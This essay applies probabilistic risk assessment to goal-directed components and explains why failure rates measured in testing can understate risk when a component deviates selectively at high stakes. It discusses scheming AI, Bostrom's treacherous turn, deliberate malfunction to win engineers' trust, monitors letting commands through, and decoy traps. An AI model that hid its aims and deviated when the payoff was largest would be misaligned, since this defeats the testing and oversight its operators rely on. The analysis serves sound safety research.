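# Why goal-directed failures correlate with high-consequence opportunities

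## What does an event tree assume about failures?

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how often a complex system will have an accident that has rarely or never happened. Because engineers can't count such accidents directly, they count smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks, and combine the counts into an estimate for the whole system. Nuclear regulators rely on the method, the aerospace and chemical industries have their own versions, and researchers have recently begun to adapt it to AI systems.

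Most of the arithmetic in an event tree is multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the protection against it fails. The failure rate is usually measured elsewhere, on a test bench or over years of uneventful service. This is mostly harmless for a corroding valve. For a component that pursues an aim of its own, such as a person or possibly an AI system, that rate may be badly wrong, because the component could behave well through years of routine and then fail when failing serves its aim. How serious this problem is depends on what the multiplication assumes.

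### The reactor study of 1975

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to persuade the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but it had no accidents to count. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the probability of each chain of component failures that could end in an accident, and then combining these probabilities. The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), issued under the name of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the work in its last year. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

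Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, describes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* how an outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a reassuring summary that passed over the uncertainty. The commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators slowly returned to the method.

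### One tree, with numbers

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event, a disturbance that might begin an accident, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. The initiating event has a frequency per year, and each branch has a probability. Each path from the initiating event to an end of the tree is an accident sequence.

The reactor study's teaching example begins with a break in a large coolant pipe. The tree then branches on four yes-or-no questions, in the order in which they matter: whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency system cools the core, whether the removal systems take radioactivity out of the air inside the building, and whether the building holds. This gives sixteen paths, but some make no physical sense. None of the other systems can run without power, so the tree needs no more branches after a power failure.

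The simplest useful event tree has one safeguard. Suppose the initiating event happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average, and the safeguard's probability of failure on demand is 0.001, meaning that it fails on average once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

| Initiating event | Safeguard | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Happens | Works | 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999 |
| Happens | Fails | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 |

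The accident is in the second row, with a frequency of 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Nobody could have observed that frequency directly. The method is attractive because it lets people calculate it from two quantities they can estimate.

For a simple safeguard, the 0.001 may come directly from failure records. But a whole cooling system will rarely have failed often enough to give a usable count, so the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. In the reactor study's example, the top of the tree is the loss of electric power to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst adds the two small probabilities (0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002). Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel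 generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities, provided that the two failures are independent. The analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in a part whose failures have been counted.

### Where independence comes in

People often say that event trees assume independence. As a description of the method that is too strong. Write f for the frequency of the initiating event I, and F for the failure of the safeguard. Then

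frequency of the accident = f × P(F | I),

where P(F | I) is the probability that the safeguard fails given that the initiating event has happened. This is always true. With a second safeguard the next factor is the probability that it fails given the initiating event and the failure of the first, and so on along the path. Each branch can depend on everything that came before it, and the multiplication stays correct.

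Independence enters with the number that the analyst writes on the branch. Let T stand for the tests or the ordinary operation in which someone counted the safeguard's failures. The count gives an estimate of P(F | T). The tree needs P(F | I). An analyst who copies the one into the place of the other has assumed that

P(F | I) = P(F | T).

An event tree assumes that a safeguard has the same probability of failing during an accident as it had when the failure data were collected. This means that nothing that differs between the two occasions, including how much harm a failure would do, can affect that probability.

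The reactor study adjusted its failure rates to the conditions in each sequence, and one sequence shows how much this can change the result. When a pressurised water reactor shuts down, its fuel goes on giving off heat, and an auxiliary feedwater system helps to carry the heat away. NRC estimated that this system would fail 4 times in 100,000 demands with the outside grid available, and 15 times in 100,000 with the grid lost. The rate was higher without the grid largely because the electric pumps then depended on the plant's diesel generators, one of which had to serve two reactors. Each reactor lost the grid about 0.2 times a year, and in a fifth of those cases the power was out for more than about an hour, too long for the normal cooling to take over in time. So the sequence had a frequency of 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year. If the team had used the failure rate for a plant with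 its grid supply intact, the same multiplication would have given 0.0000016, which is nearly four times too low.

Engineers more often use "independence" for a relation between two components, and their best-known warnings are about that relation. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's teaching text, cautions that real systems may fail far more often than a calculation with independent components suggests, so the calculated results are suitable for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. This warning covers common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts. The assumption about P(F | I) is separate, and it can be false even in a tree with only one safeguard, where there is no second component for the first to depend on.

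### Where the rates come from

Failure data for hardware come in two forms. One is a probability per demand, for equipment that waits until it is needed. For a diesel generator, this is the number of failed starts divided by the number of attempts. The other is a rate per hour, for equipment that is running or standing by. A count of starts doesn't show how long a generator will run after starting, which may be three hours or three hundred.

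An hourly failure rate has to be converted to a probability before it can go on a branch. Suppose a standby valve breaks, unnoticed, at a rate of one in a million per hour, and staff test it every 30 days (720 hours). A valve that breaks between tests stays broken for half the interval on average, so the probability that it is broken when needed is about 0.000001 × 720 / 2, or 0.00036. This formula is also based on a version of the assumption, that the time when the valve is needed is unrelated to whether it is broken.

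No single plant has enough equipment failures to supply the probabilities for a whole event tree. The reactor study had a few hundred reactor-years of experience, which was too little for most components, so it took much of its data from wider industry, including fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical works. When the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, compiled a database of generic failure rates, it likewise noted that one plant's history cannot be expected to give statistically meaningful numbers for every component, and that most assessments combine generic and local data. In the United States, the national figures now come from pooled operating records. One NRC compilation covered about 50 component types and 150 combinations of component type and failure mode, and Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) updated the industry averages with records through 2020. A typical entry, for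 the automatic switch that moves equipment from one power supply to another, lists one failure mode, "fail to operate", with a probability based on records from 1998 to 2002 (Idaho National Laboratory, 2007).

These averages are rough. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* warns that components with the same description can have widely different failure rates even at the same temperature and in the same environment, and the reactor study gave most of its component rates an uncertainty of a factor of 10 or 100. A pump in a chemical works does not sit in radioactive steam, so specialists judged how accident conditions would affect each component, and the study raised its rates accordingly. This was a sensible correction to bring P(F | T) closer to P(F | I), but it accounted only for heat, steam and radiation, not for the number of people living downwind.

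### Why a valve does not care who lives downwind

Analysts had good reason to assume that hardware failures don't depend on what is at stake. Vesely and colleagues list the possible faults in an ordinary doorbell, including corroded contacts, a clapper broken by a knock, a short circuit in the coil and a battery with a leaking case. Moisture, vibration, age and bad workmanship cause these faults, and none of these causes depends on who is at the door. A corroded contact is as likely to silence the bell for a neighbour with an urgent warning as for a parcel delivery.

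Two valves under the same physical conditions, including age, temperature, maintenance and manufacturing flaws, are equally likely to stick, even if one is near a city and the other is in a desert. The chance of failure can still be linked to the consequences indirectly, for instance if the plant near the city gets better maintenance or if the storm that threatens the city also floods the valve. Such links arise from differences in physical conditions, and an analyst can look for them there.

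The reactor study relied on this reasoning to estimate deaths from releases of radioactivity. It multiplied the probability of a release by the probability of the weather conditions and the probability of a given number of people being in the path of the radioactivity. This is valid only if releases are no more likely when winds are bad or in crowded districts. The study argued that this was so, finding it "difficult to visualize" how an accident and the local population density could affect each other. It noted one exception, violent weather that causes an accident, but replied that the same turbulence would quickly dilute the radioactivity.

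The argument is convincing for pipes and pumps, but it would not hold for a saboteur, who can choose which plant to attack and in what wind. The NRC left deliberate human acts out of its risk figures because, it said, no comprehensive method existed for estimating the probability of sabotage.

### Random faults, stakes and payoff

A *deviation* is any departure from intended behaviour, whatever the cause, by a component, which may be a valve, a person or a piece of software. A *random fault* is a failure whose occurrence does not depend on what the component would gain by it. This definition is broader than the usual one in reliability engineering, where "random" failures occur at a constant rate and failures from wear are counted separately. A worn bearing fails more often each year, but its failure is still a random fault because it gains nothing by failing.

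The *stakes* of a situation are the harm to people or property if the component deviates in it. The *payoff* is what the component gains from deviating, judged by its own aim. High stakes don't guarantee a high payoff. If thieves offer a night watchman a share of the goods to leave a warehouse door unlocked, the stakes are the owner's loss and the payoff is the watchman's share, and both grow with the value of the goods. But if he is tempted to ignore a smoke alarm, lives may be at stake while he gains only an undisturbed nap. The idea of payoff doesn't apply to a valve, because a valve has no aim.

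A random fault is independent of payoff by definition. Whether it is also independent of the stakes is a factual question, but the physics of corrosion and wear make that a plausible starting assumption for hardware.

### AI components in the tree

In the two-step example, an AI system can either cause the initiating event or serve as the safeguard. A software agent with permission to run commands on a company's servers may delete records or open an outside connection. Either action is an initiating event, with a frequency per year. If the company uses a second model to read the agent's commands and block the dangerous ones, that model is a safeguard, and the share of dangerous commands it misses in testing looks much like a probability of failure on demand.

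Researchers have begun to build models with this structure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of the events that start a sequence, times the probability that the whole sequence follows, times the harm at the end. They have mainly applied this to cyberattacks in which AI assists a human attacker. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from the 1975 reactor study but doubt that its methods transfer easily, because classical risk assessment relies on analysts identifying in advance how a system can fail, and a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting can fail in too many ways.

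Solving that difficulty would still leave the problem of the borrowed rate. Suppose the analyst knows that the failure to worry about is a monitoring model letting a dangerous command through, and has carefully measured one miss in 1,000 test cases. The analyst still needs the probability of a miss on the accident branch. If misses are random faults and the branch has the same physical and computational conditions as the tests, one in 1,000 is a fair entry. If the monitor has an aim that some commands would serve, the probability also depends on how much it would gain by letting this particular command through, and an average over test cases where it had nothing to gain doesn't measure that effect.

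## Why would a goal-directed component deviate most where it has most to gain?

A monitoring model with its own aim might miss more of the commands that serve that aim, or fewer, depending on what it stands to gain and lose by missing them. Working that out first requires a way to distinguish a component that has an aim from one that only appears to have one.

### How to tell whether a component has an aim

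*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A component that meets this definition is goal-directed in the sense used here. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it stops the water as well as a plug would, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

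Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If someone swaps the two cheese probabilities and the mouse knows it, the mouse goes left. If the cheese probabilities stay the same but the mouse slips with probability 0.75, it does best to choose left, because it will probably slip to the right. A mouse that did this would be very unlikely to be acting out of habit.

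Where the mouse runs after someone moves the cheese shows what it wants only if it knows the cheese has moved. Otherwise, it runs to where it has learnt the cheese usually is.

Under this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Similarly, for most systems that learn from rewards, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, because the system's behaviour is fixed once training ends and in general only retraining would adapt it to new consequences. A language model is a less clear case. Its parameters are usually fixed after training too, but it can read a description of what its actions will cause and may act differently as a result. If it does,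 it seems to meet the definition without retraining.

The same test also separates goal-directed deviations from random faults. A *goal-directed deviation* occurs because it serves an aim the component is pursuing, and would not occur if it stopped serving that aim. Goal-directed components also have random faults. A night watchman who takes bribes may also fall asleep on duty, and he would have fallen asleep whatever was in the warehouse. To find out which kind of miss a monitoring model makes, an experimenter would change the consequences of a miss, tell the model, and see whether the misses change.

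### When deviating pays

Suppose that a deviation succeeds with probability p and then brings the component a payoff G. If it fails, someone catches the component, and it suffers a penalty L. Deviating also has an internal cost c, which the component bears either way. For a person this could be guilt or the effort of planning. Behaving as intended brings nothing extra. A component that weighs these quantities deviates when

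pG > (1 − p)L + c,

that is, when the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty plus the internal cost. Dividing by p gives the payoff above which deviating is worthwhile:

G > ((1 − p)L + c) / p.

Suppose thieves offer the watchman a bribe to leave the warehouse door unlocked. If he were caught, losing his job and paying a fine would cost him $50,000, and he would want at least $5,000 to overcome his distaste for betraying his employer. With a 90% chance of getting away with it, his threshold for accepting is (0.1 × $50,000 + $5,000) / 0.9, or about $11,000, so he turns down $10,000 and accepts $12,000. With only a 50% chance, the threshold rises to (0.5 × $50,000 + $5,000) / 0.5 = $60,000, and he turns down anything up to that amount.

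*Selectivity* is the degree to which the probability of deviation rises with the payoff. The watchman is as selective as possible, because his probability of deviating jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The probability rises gradually for a group of watchmen with different consciences, or for one watchman whose employer can only guess at his conscience.

The watchman is selective because of the guilt and risk of punishment on the right-hand side of the rule. If he felt no guilt and nobody could ever catch him, he would take a small bribe as readily as a large one. Guilt and the risk of punishment deter him from taking small bribes, but a large enough bribe still outweighs them. So a supervisor who punishes every lapse may greatly lower the watchman's average failure rate without changing what he does when the offer is large enough.

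### What the argument needs

The decision rule makes the deviations of a goal-directed component gather in the situations that an event tree is meant to find only if several other things are true:

1. The component has an aim that conflicts with its task.
2. The aim stays the same from one situation to the next.
3. The component recognises an opportunity when it meets one.
4. Its payoff rises with the harm to others.
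5. Success is not so much less likely at high stakes that the effect cancels out.

A component with no conflicting aim gains nothing by deviating, so its deviations are all random faults. People sometimes have conflicting aims, but it is disputed whether advanced AI systems will. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined one version of this possibility, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He acknowledged that the number was a gut estimate.

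A conflict between aim and task can also appear after years of agreement. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose final aim is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so its aim and task agree. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its aim hasn't changed, but it now has more options. An inspector who compared its aim and task before that point would have found no conflict.

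It is more doubtful that goals are stable in models trained by present methods than in people. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that a model's goal-directedness will be "messy", with goals and abilities mixed up with local habits and impulses. Such a model might deviate on one kind of task and not on another for reasons that have little to do with how much it stands to gain. Its deviations would then look much like random faults, and a failure rate measured in testing would be less misleading.

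The decision rule uses the component's own estimates of p and G, which may be badly wrong, so the component may misjudge its opportunities. Carlsmith uses "situational awareness" to mean that a model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and how the world works in general. He expects advanced systems that carry out real tasks on the open internet to have it by default, because it is useful for those tasks and the information is available.

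But a component needs more than general knowledge of its situation to tell a real opening from a trap. Suppose developers plant false openings, so that half of the apparent opportunities are traps that always catch the component. Its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and with the same losses as in the watchman example, the threshold payoff rises from about 11 to about 72. These traps make the component more cautious, but it still deviates where the payoffs are largest. The traps would weaken the correlation only if the large openings looked the most suspicious, which they may well do.

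The fourth premise links the component's payoff to the harm that concerns the analyst. The two rise together for the bribed watchman, and likely also for a system that seeks power, since the more it controls, the less anyone else does. With other goals, they may not. Carlsmith describes models that value the reward signal itself within one episode, the period over which training pushes the model to do well. If every exercise carried the same reward, such a model would gain as much from tampering with the scoring of a trivial exercise as from tampering with a dangerous one. It could deviate very selectively, where doing so raised its score, without deviating more often where people would get hurt. (Carlsmith adds that it might still try to escape human control if that were the way to the reward.) So to tell whether a goal-directed component's deviations will be found on the accident branch,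 an analyst also needs to know its goal.

### Guarding what is valuable

Owners protect valuable things more carefully than cheap ones, and this can undo the correlation between payoff and deviation. Suppose the watchman works some nights at an ordinary warehouse, where he has a 90% chance of getting away with it and thieves offer him $20,000. On other nights he works at a jewellery store with cameras, where his chance is 50% and the offer is $50,000. He opens the warehouse because the offer is above his threshold there of about $11,000, but he keeps the jewellery store shut because the offer is below his threshold there of $60,000. He therefore deviates where the payoff is lower. If the jewellery store offer rose to $70,000, he would open both doors, and his deviation would show no relation to payoff.

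How good does the protection have to be? The rule can be rearranged to give the chance of success above which a deviation pays:

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

| Payoff (thousands of dollars) | Chance of success above which the watchman deviates |
|---|---|
| 11 | 90% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1.1% |

To keep the watchman honest when payoffs are large, the owner must make success about ten times less likely for every tenfold increase in the payoff. An owner can do this for a vault, but it is hard to do for a city. Much of the later dispute over terrorism risk was about attackers who wait for good odds. Protection also has to be based on the payoff to the component, because an owner who guards what he himself would hate to lose may leave open something with a larger payoff for the component.

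Owners can also raise the penalty, but only up to what a watchman has to lose. The limit may be even lower for an AI system. Bostrom points out that an AI might expect its programmers to replace it, after shutting it down, with a somewhat different system that has much the same goal. It would then have little reason to mind being shut down. L would be close to zero, the decision rule would reduce to pG > c, and deterrence would depend entirely on lowering p or raising c.

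He adds that such an AI might even malfunction on purpose to reassure the engineers who examine the failure and lead them to trust its successor more. This deviation would be goal-directed, but it would happen openly and at low stakes, and its benefit would come much later. An analyst who looked only for deviations in high-stakes situations would mistake it for a random fault.

### Waiting for a better chance

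The decision rule so far treats each opportunity separately, but a component that expects a better one later has more to lose by getting caught today. Suppose the watchman is sure that he will one day have a 90% chance at $1 million. In thousands of dollars, he values this at 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 50 − 5 = 890. If getting caught today would cost him that chance, his penalty today is 940 instead of 50, and his threshold rises from about 11 to (0.1 × 940 + 5) / 0.9 = 110. He now refuses offers of $50,000 or $100,000 that he would otherwise have accepted, so his record looks better, but only because he is protecting his chance at the $1 million.

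Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is this argument applied to an AI whose abilities grow. In his story, people have seen over many years that smarter automated systems have fewer accidents. Researchers then test a new and more general AI in a closed environment, where it cooperates more as it gets smarter. They conclude that it is safe and release it. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own aim. The researchers relied on a real pattern, but it held only while the AI was weak, because cooperation was the best policy for a weak system whatever its aim.

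*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains the change by two thresholds in ability. Past one, the system can take by force what it previously had to trade for, and past the other, it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. In the decision rule, p rises and L falls at about the same time, so the payoff needed for a deviation can drop suddenly.

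Carlsmith gives a more detailed argument that starts from training. *Scheming* broadly means an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, but Carlsmith reserves the word for models that perform well in training specifically to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. Such a model needs situational awareness, an aim that extends beyond the training episode, and the belief that performing well now will bring power later. Training alters models that perform badly, so a model with an unintended aim may perform well to keep that aim intact. Carlsmith worries mainly because a very wide variety of aims would give a model this incentive, whereas the aims that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. If training settles on an aim that produces good performance, it could easily be one of the many that give a model reason to scheme.

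He also gives several reasons why waiting might be a bad plan. Training keeps adjusting a model that performs well, and it may change the aim the model was trying to protect. He credits Katja Grace with the further point that once a model performs well for the sake of a later payoff, it behaves the same way in training whatever its final aim is, so nothing in training holds that aim in place and it may drift. A model that expected this would have less reason to wait. Even if the aim survived, the opportunity might never come, or might bring too little power to justify waiting.

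If the watchman thinks there is only a 10% chance that his million-dollar opening will arrive, it is worth 89 to him instead of 890. His threshold then falls from 110 to 21, not far above what it would be if he ignored the future. Carlsmith does mention ways around the drift problem. For instance, if AI systems tend to end up with similar aims anyway, a model's aims may be served about as well whichever of them gets the power.

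Carlsmith's other objections are about whether training would produce a patient model. A model with a long-term aim has to use some of its reasoning to work out how to serve that aim and to watch for opportunities, which leaves less for the task. It may therefore perform worse than a model without such an aim, and training selects for performance. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises long-term aims whenever they reduce its reward. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase both pressures on purpose, for example by giving models less time to think.

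Another objection concerns timing. A system has to learn that it should hide its aim before it does anything to reveal it, and an early system may hide it badly. This objection works well against the idea of an AI that plots from the beginning. It is much weaker against Bostrom's sponsor example, where the system has nothing to hide until it discovers the new option, and by then it may be quite capable of hiding it.

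Most of these objections are to the assumption that the component is patient, but a component can be selective without being patient. One that ignores the future still follows the simple rule, with a threshold of 11 instead of 110. With this lower threshold, its smaller deviations would appear in ordinary service, where people could notice and count them.

### What people do when the prize gets bigger

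Far more experiments have been done on people than on any other goal-directed component, and they don't show a simple rise in dishonesty with payoff. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies in which people could gain by misreporting something only they knew. People lied surprisingly little, although economists had long assumed that people in this position would lie whenever they could gain by it.

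In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to what they report. In *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017), participants won a prize if they said they had rolled a 5. The prize was $1, $5, $20 or $50, with 75 people at each level. No one watched the roll, but participants might have suspected that the experimenters had some way of finding out. To remove this worry, other participants played a version in which they thought of a number, rolled the die, and won if they said the two matched. Nobody could check what number they had thought of. If everyone were honest, one in six would win in either version, so the share of winners above that gives an estimate of how many of the losers lied.

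| Prize | Claimed a win, might be exposed | Losers who lied (estimate) | Claimed a win, could not be exposed | Losers who lied (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

A larger prize made no significant difference to lying when participants might be exposed, but lying increased with the prize when they could not be, although the figures are noisy, as expected with groups of 75. Kajackaite and Gneezy explain that people lie when the gain outweighs their aversion to lying plus their fear of exposure, and that this fear grows with the gain. They suggest that a $50 prize may have made participants wonder whether someone would try to catch liars. Like the watchman at the jewellery store, participants were less confident of success when the prize was large, and this hid an effect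 that reappeared once success was certain.

Lying also rose slowly with the size of the prize. A prize 50 times larger roughly doubled the estimated share of liars, and at least half the participants did not lie at any prize level. Kajackaite and Gneezy distinguish people who would never lie, people who would lie for any gain, and people who would lie only if the gain exceeded their price. Only the third type is selective, so a group's selectivity depends on how many such people it contains and whether their prices fall within the range of prizes offered.

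One of their variations paired each player with another participant, who received the prize if the player reported no match and nothing if the player claimed one. The other person's loss therefore grew with the player's gain. The share of players who claimed a match was 28% at $1 and 29% at $5, but 49% at $20 and $50. The selectivity argument predicts this increase, which occurred even though claiming a match harmed someone else.

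Other experiments give mixed results. According to Kajackaite and Gneezy, Gibson and colleagues (2013) asked participants to play a chief executive reporting company earnings, and lying rose from 18% to 79% as honesty became more expensive. But these participants had been told that misreporting was legal, which probably lowered both their fear and their guilt. In another experiment, people flipped coins at home and reported the results by telephone. They cheated very little, even though nobody could have checked. In a 2016 version of their paper, Abeler and colleagues found that the average report barely increased when the stakes rose 500-fold. Kajackaite and Gneezy note, however, that this finding relied largely on their own data, so it is not much of an independent check.

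### When the internal cost grows with the harm

The most surprising result is that people were more likely to try to return a lost wallet when they had more to gain by keeping it. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants gave each wallet to an employee, said they had found it on the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a shopping list and the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the team also tried $94.15, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

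Of 279 leading academic economists asked to predict the American results, only 29% correctly said that reporting would rise with the amount of money, while 49% said that it would fall.

Security cameras, witnesses and differences in state law on lost property made no meaningful difference to the effect of the money, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain it. More than 98% of the cash came back in the wallets that the team collected, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that employees had two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to see themselves as thieves. To separate these motives, the team handed in some wallets with money but without the key, which is useful only to the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, so the harm to the owner mattered. In surveys, people said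 that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no clear difference to that feeling. Reluctance to see oneself as a thief therefore seems to grow with the amount one would gain.

The study weakens the selectivity argument less than you might think from the headline figures. An employee who never writes to the owner of an empty wallet has probably just not bothered, which is closer to a random fault than to theft. Money may have made some employees take more care, which would raise the reporting rate even if others were tempted. And as Scientific American points out, we can't infer from the results what passers-by would do with wallets they found on the street. An employee at a counter has an official role and has just accepted responsibility for the wallet in front of a stranger.

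Still, the wallets show that the c in the decision rule need not be constant. Go back to the watchman with a 90% chance of success, and suppose that his internal cost is 5 + kG, so that each extra dollar of payoff, with the harm that goes along with it, adds k dollars' worth of guilt. The rule becomes

(p − k)G > (1 − p)L + 5.

With k = 0.5 the threshold rises from about 11 to 25, and with k = 0.8 it rises to 100. Once k reaches 0.9, guilt grows at least as fast as the expected gain, and no bribe is large enough. If guilt starts small and grows faster and faster, the correlation can reverse. If the watchman's guilt is 5 + 0.01G², he accepts bribes between about $13,000 and $77,000 and refuses everything above that. His deviations would still be goal-directed, but they wouldn't contribute to the worst accident sequences.

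Guilt may instead level off, so that people feel much the same about stealing $10 million as about stealing $1 million. Suppose the watchman's guilt over accepting G thousand dollars is 5 + 0.9G, up to a maximum of 40. He refuses every offer up to $40,000 and accepts every larger one. Up to $40,000, he behaves exactly like a watchman whose guilt never stops growing.

An analyst who hopes that an internal aversion to dishonesty will restrain a component needs to know how strong that aversion is when the harm is as great as in the accident sequence. The evidence on people covers only small sums. The largest prize in the dice games was $50 and the fullest wallet held $94.15, and Kajackaite and Gneezy themselves wondered what their participants would have done for $500. Whether AI systems have any such aversion has to be tested by experiments on the models themselves.

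## How much does the correlation change a risk estimate?

We don't know whether a given AI system deviates more often when the stakes are high, but if it does, we can calculate how much an average failure rate would understate the risk.

### The term that multiplication leaves out

Suppose a component handles many tasks. On each task it has some probability d of deviating, and a deviation would do some harm h. The expected loss on that task is d × h, and the expected loss per task is the average of d × h over all of them. Analysts rarely have that average. More often, a testing team has measured the mean deviation rate and someone else has estimated the mean harm, so the analyst multiplies the two means. The correct formula has a second term:

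expected loss per task = mean deviation rate × mean harm + covariance of the two.

Each task's deviation probability is some amount above or below the mean, and so is its harm. The covariance is the product of these two differences, averaged over all the tasks. As the textbook section *Covariance and Correlation* explains, the covariance is positive if large values of one quantity tend to occur with large values of the other, and negative if they tend to occur with small ones.

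Suppose the component faces two tasks. On the first, it deviates with probability 0.1 and would do 1 unit of harm. On the second, it deviates with probability 0.3 and would do 9 units. The mean probability is 0.2 and the mean harm is 5, so multiplying them gives an estimated loss of 1 unit per task. The true average loss is (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 9) / 2 = 1.4. The difference of 0.4 is the covariance between probability and harm. The first task is 0.1 below the mean probability and 4 below the mean harm, and the second is above them by the same amounts, so the product is 0.4 for each task.

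The covariance is the average of (d − d̄)(h − h̄), where d̄ and h̄ are the means of d and h. Expanding the product gives the average of dh minus d̄h̄, and adding d̄h̄ to both sides gives the formula above.

*Covariance of Dependent Random Variables* proves that independent quantities have zero covariance. So if a valve is as likely to stick near a city as in a desert, an analyst can safely multiply its average chance of failure by the average harm. For a selective component whose payoff rises with the harm, the covariance is positive and can be much larger than that product.

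### A million tasks a year

Suppose a company gives an AI system a million tasks a year. On 100 of them, perhaps because they involve the company's main database, a deviation would cause 1,000 units of harm. On the other 999,900, it would cause 1 unit. Averaged across all tasks, the harm from a deviation would be about 1.1 units. The system deviates 100 times a year, an average rate of one in 10,000 tasks.

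If the deviations fall at random, the expected loss is 100 × 1.1, or about 110 units a year. Each deviation has a one in 10,000 chance of falling on a costly task, so this happens about once a century. In nearly all years, the company loses 100 units.

If all 100 deviations fall on the costly tasks, the company loses 100,000 units a year, about 900 times as much as before, even though the average deviation rate and the average harm haven't changed. Per task, the product of the averages is still 0.00011, and the covariance is about 0.0999.

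Suppose instead that the system deliberately places only one deviation a year and the other 99 are random faults. A 1,000-unit loss that would have happened once a century now happens every year. The expected annual loss is therefore 1,000 + 99 × 1.1, or about 1,109 units, ten times the figure if all 100 were random.

The correlation behind this tenfold increase is very weak. A correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If each task is scored 1 for a deviation and 0 for none, the correlation between that score and the harm at stake is 1 when the system deliberately aims all 100 deviations at high-stakes tasks. With only one deliberate deviation, the correlation is 0.01, which most researchers would treat as no relationship.

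### How selective does the component have to be?

A component may also be partly selective, deviating more often on high-stakes tasks without choosing particular ones. The next table keeps the total at 100 deviations a year and varies how much more likely a deviation is on a high-stakes task than on a low-stakes one.

| Likelihood of deviating on a costly task, compared with a cheap one | Costly deviations per year | Expected loss per year |
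|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.01 | 110 |
| 2 times | 0.02 | 120 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 200 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 times | 9 | 9,200 |
| Deviates only on costly tasks | 100 | 100,000 |

Weak selectivity makes little difference to the estimate. In the dice games where nobody could expose a liar, a prize 50 times larger roughly doubled the estimated share of liars. If deviations rose with the stakes about that fast, the expected loss would be perhaps 120 to 140 units instead of 110. That increase is far smaller than the usual uncertainty in a component's failure rate, so an analyst could reasonably ignore it.

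The loss becomes serious when the ratio reaches about a hundred, even though the system then deviates on only 1% of the high-stakes tasks. The watchman with a fixed price is far more selective. If the high-stakes tasks are above his threshold and the low-stakes ones are below it, he is in the last row of the table.

An analyst can avoid calculating the covariance by measuring the deviation rate separately for low-harm and high-harm tasks, multiplying each rate by the harm at stake in that group, and adding the results. In this example, each extra percentage point in the deviation rate on high-harm tasks adds 1,000 units of harm a year. The first such increase would raise the overall deviation rate only from 100 to 101 in a million.

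### Limits on the size of the error

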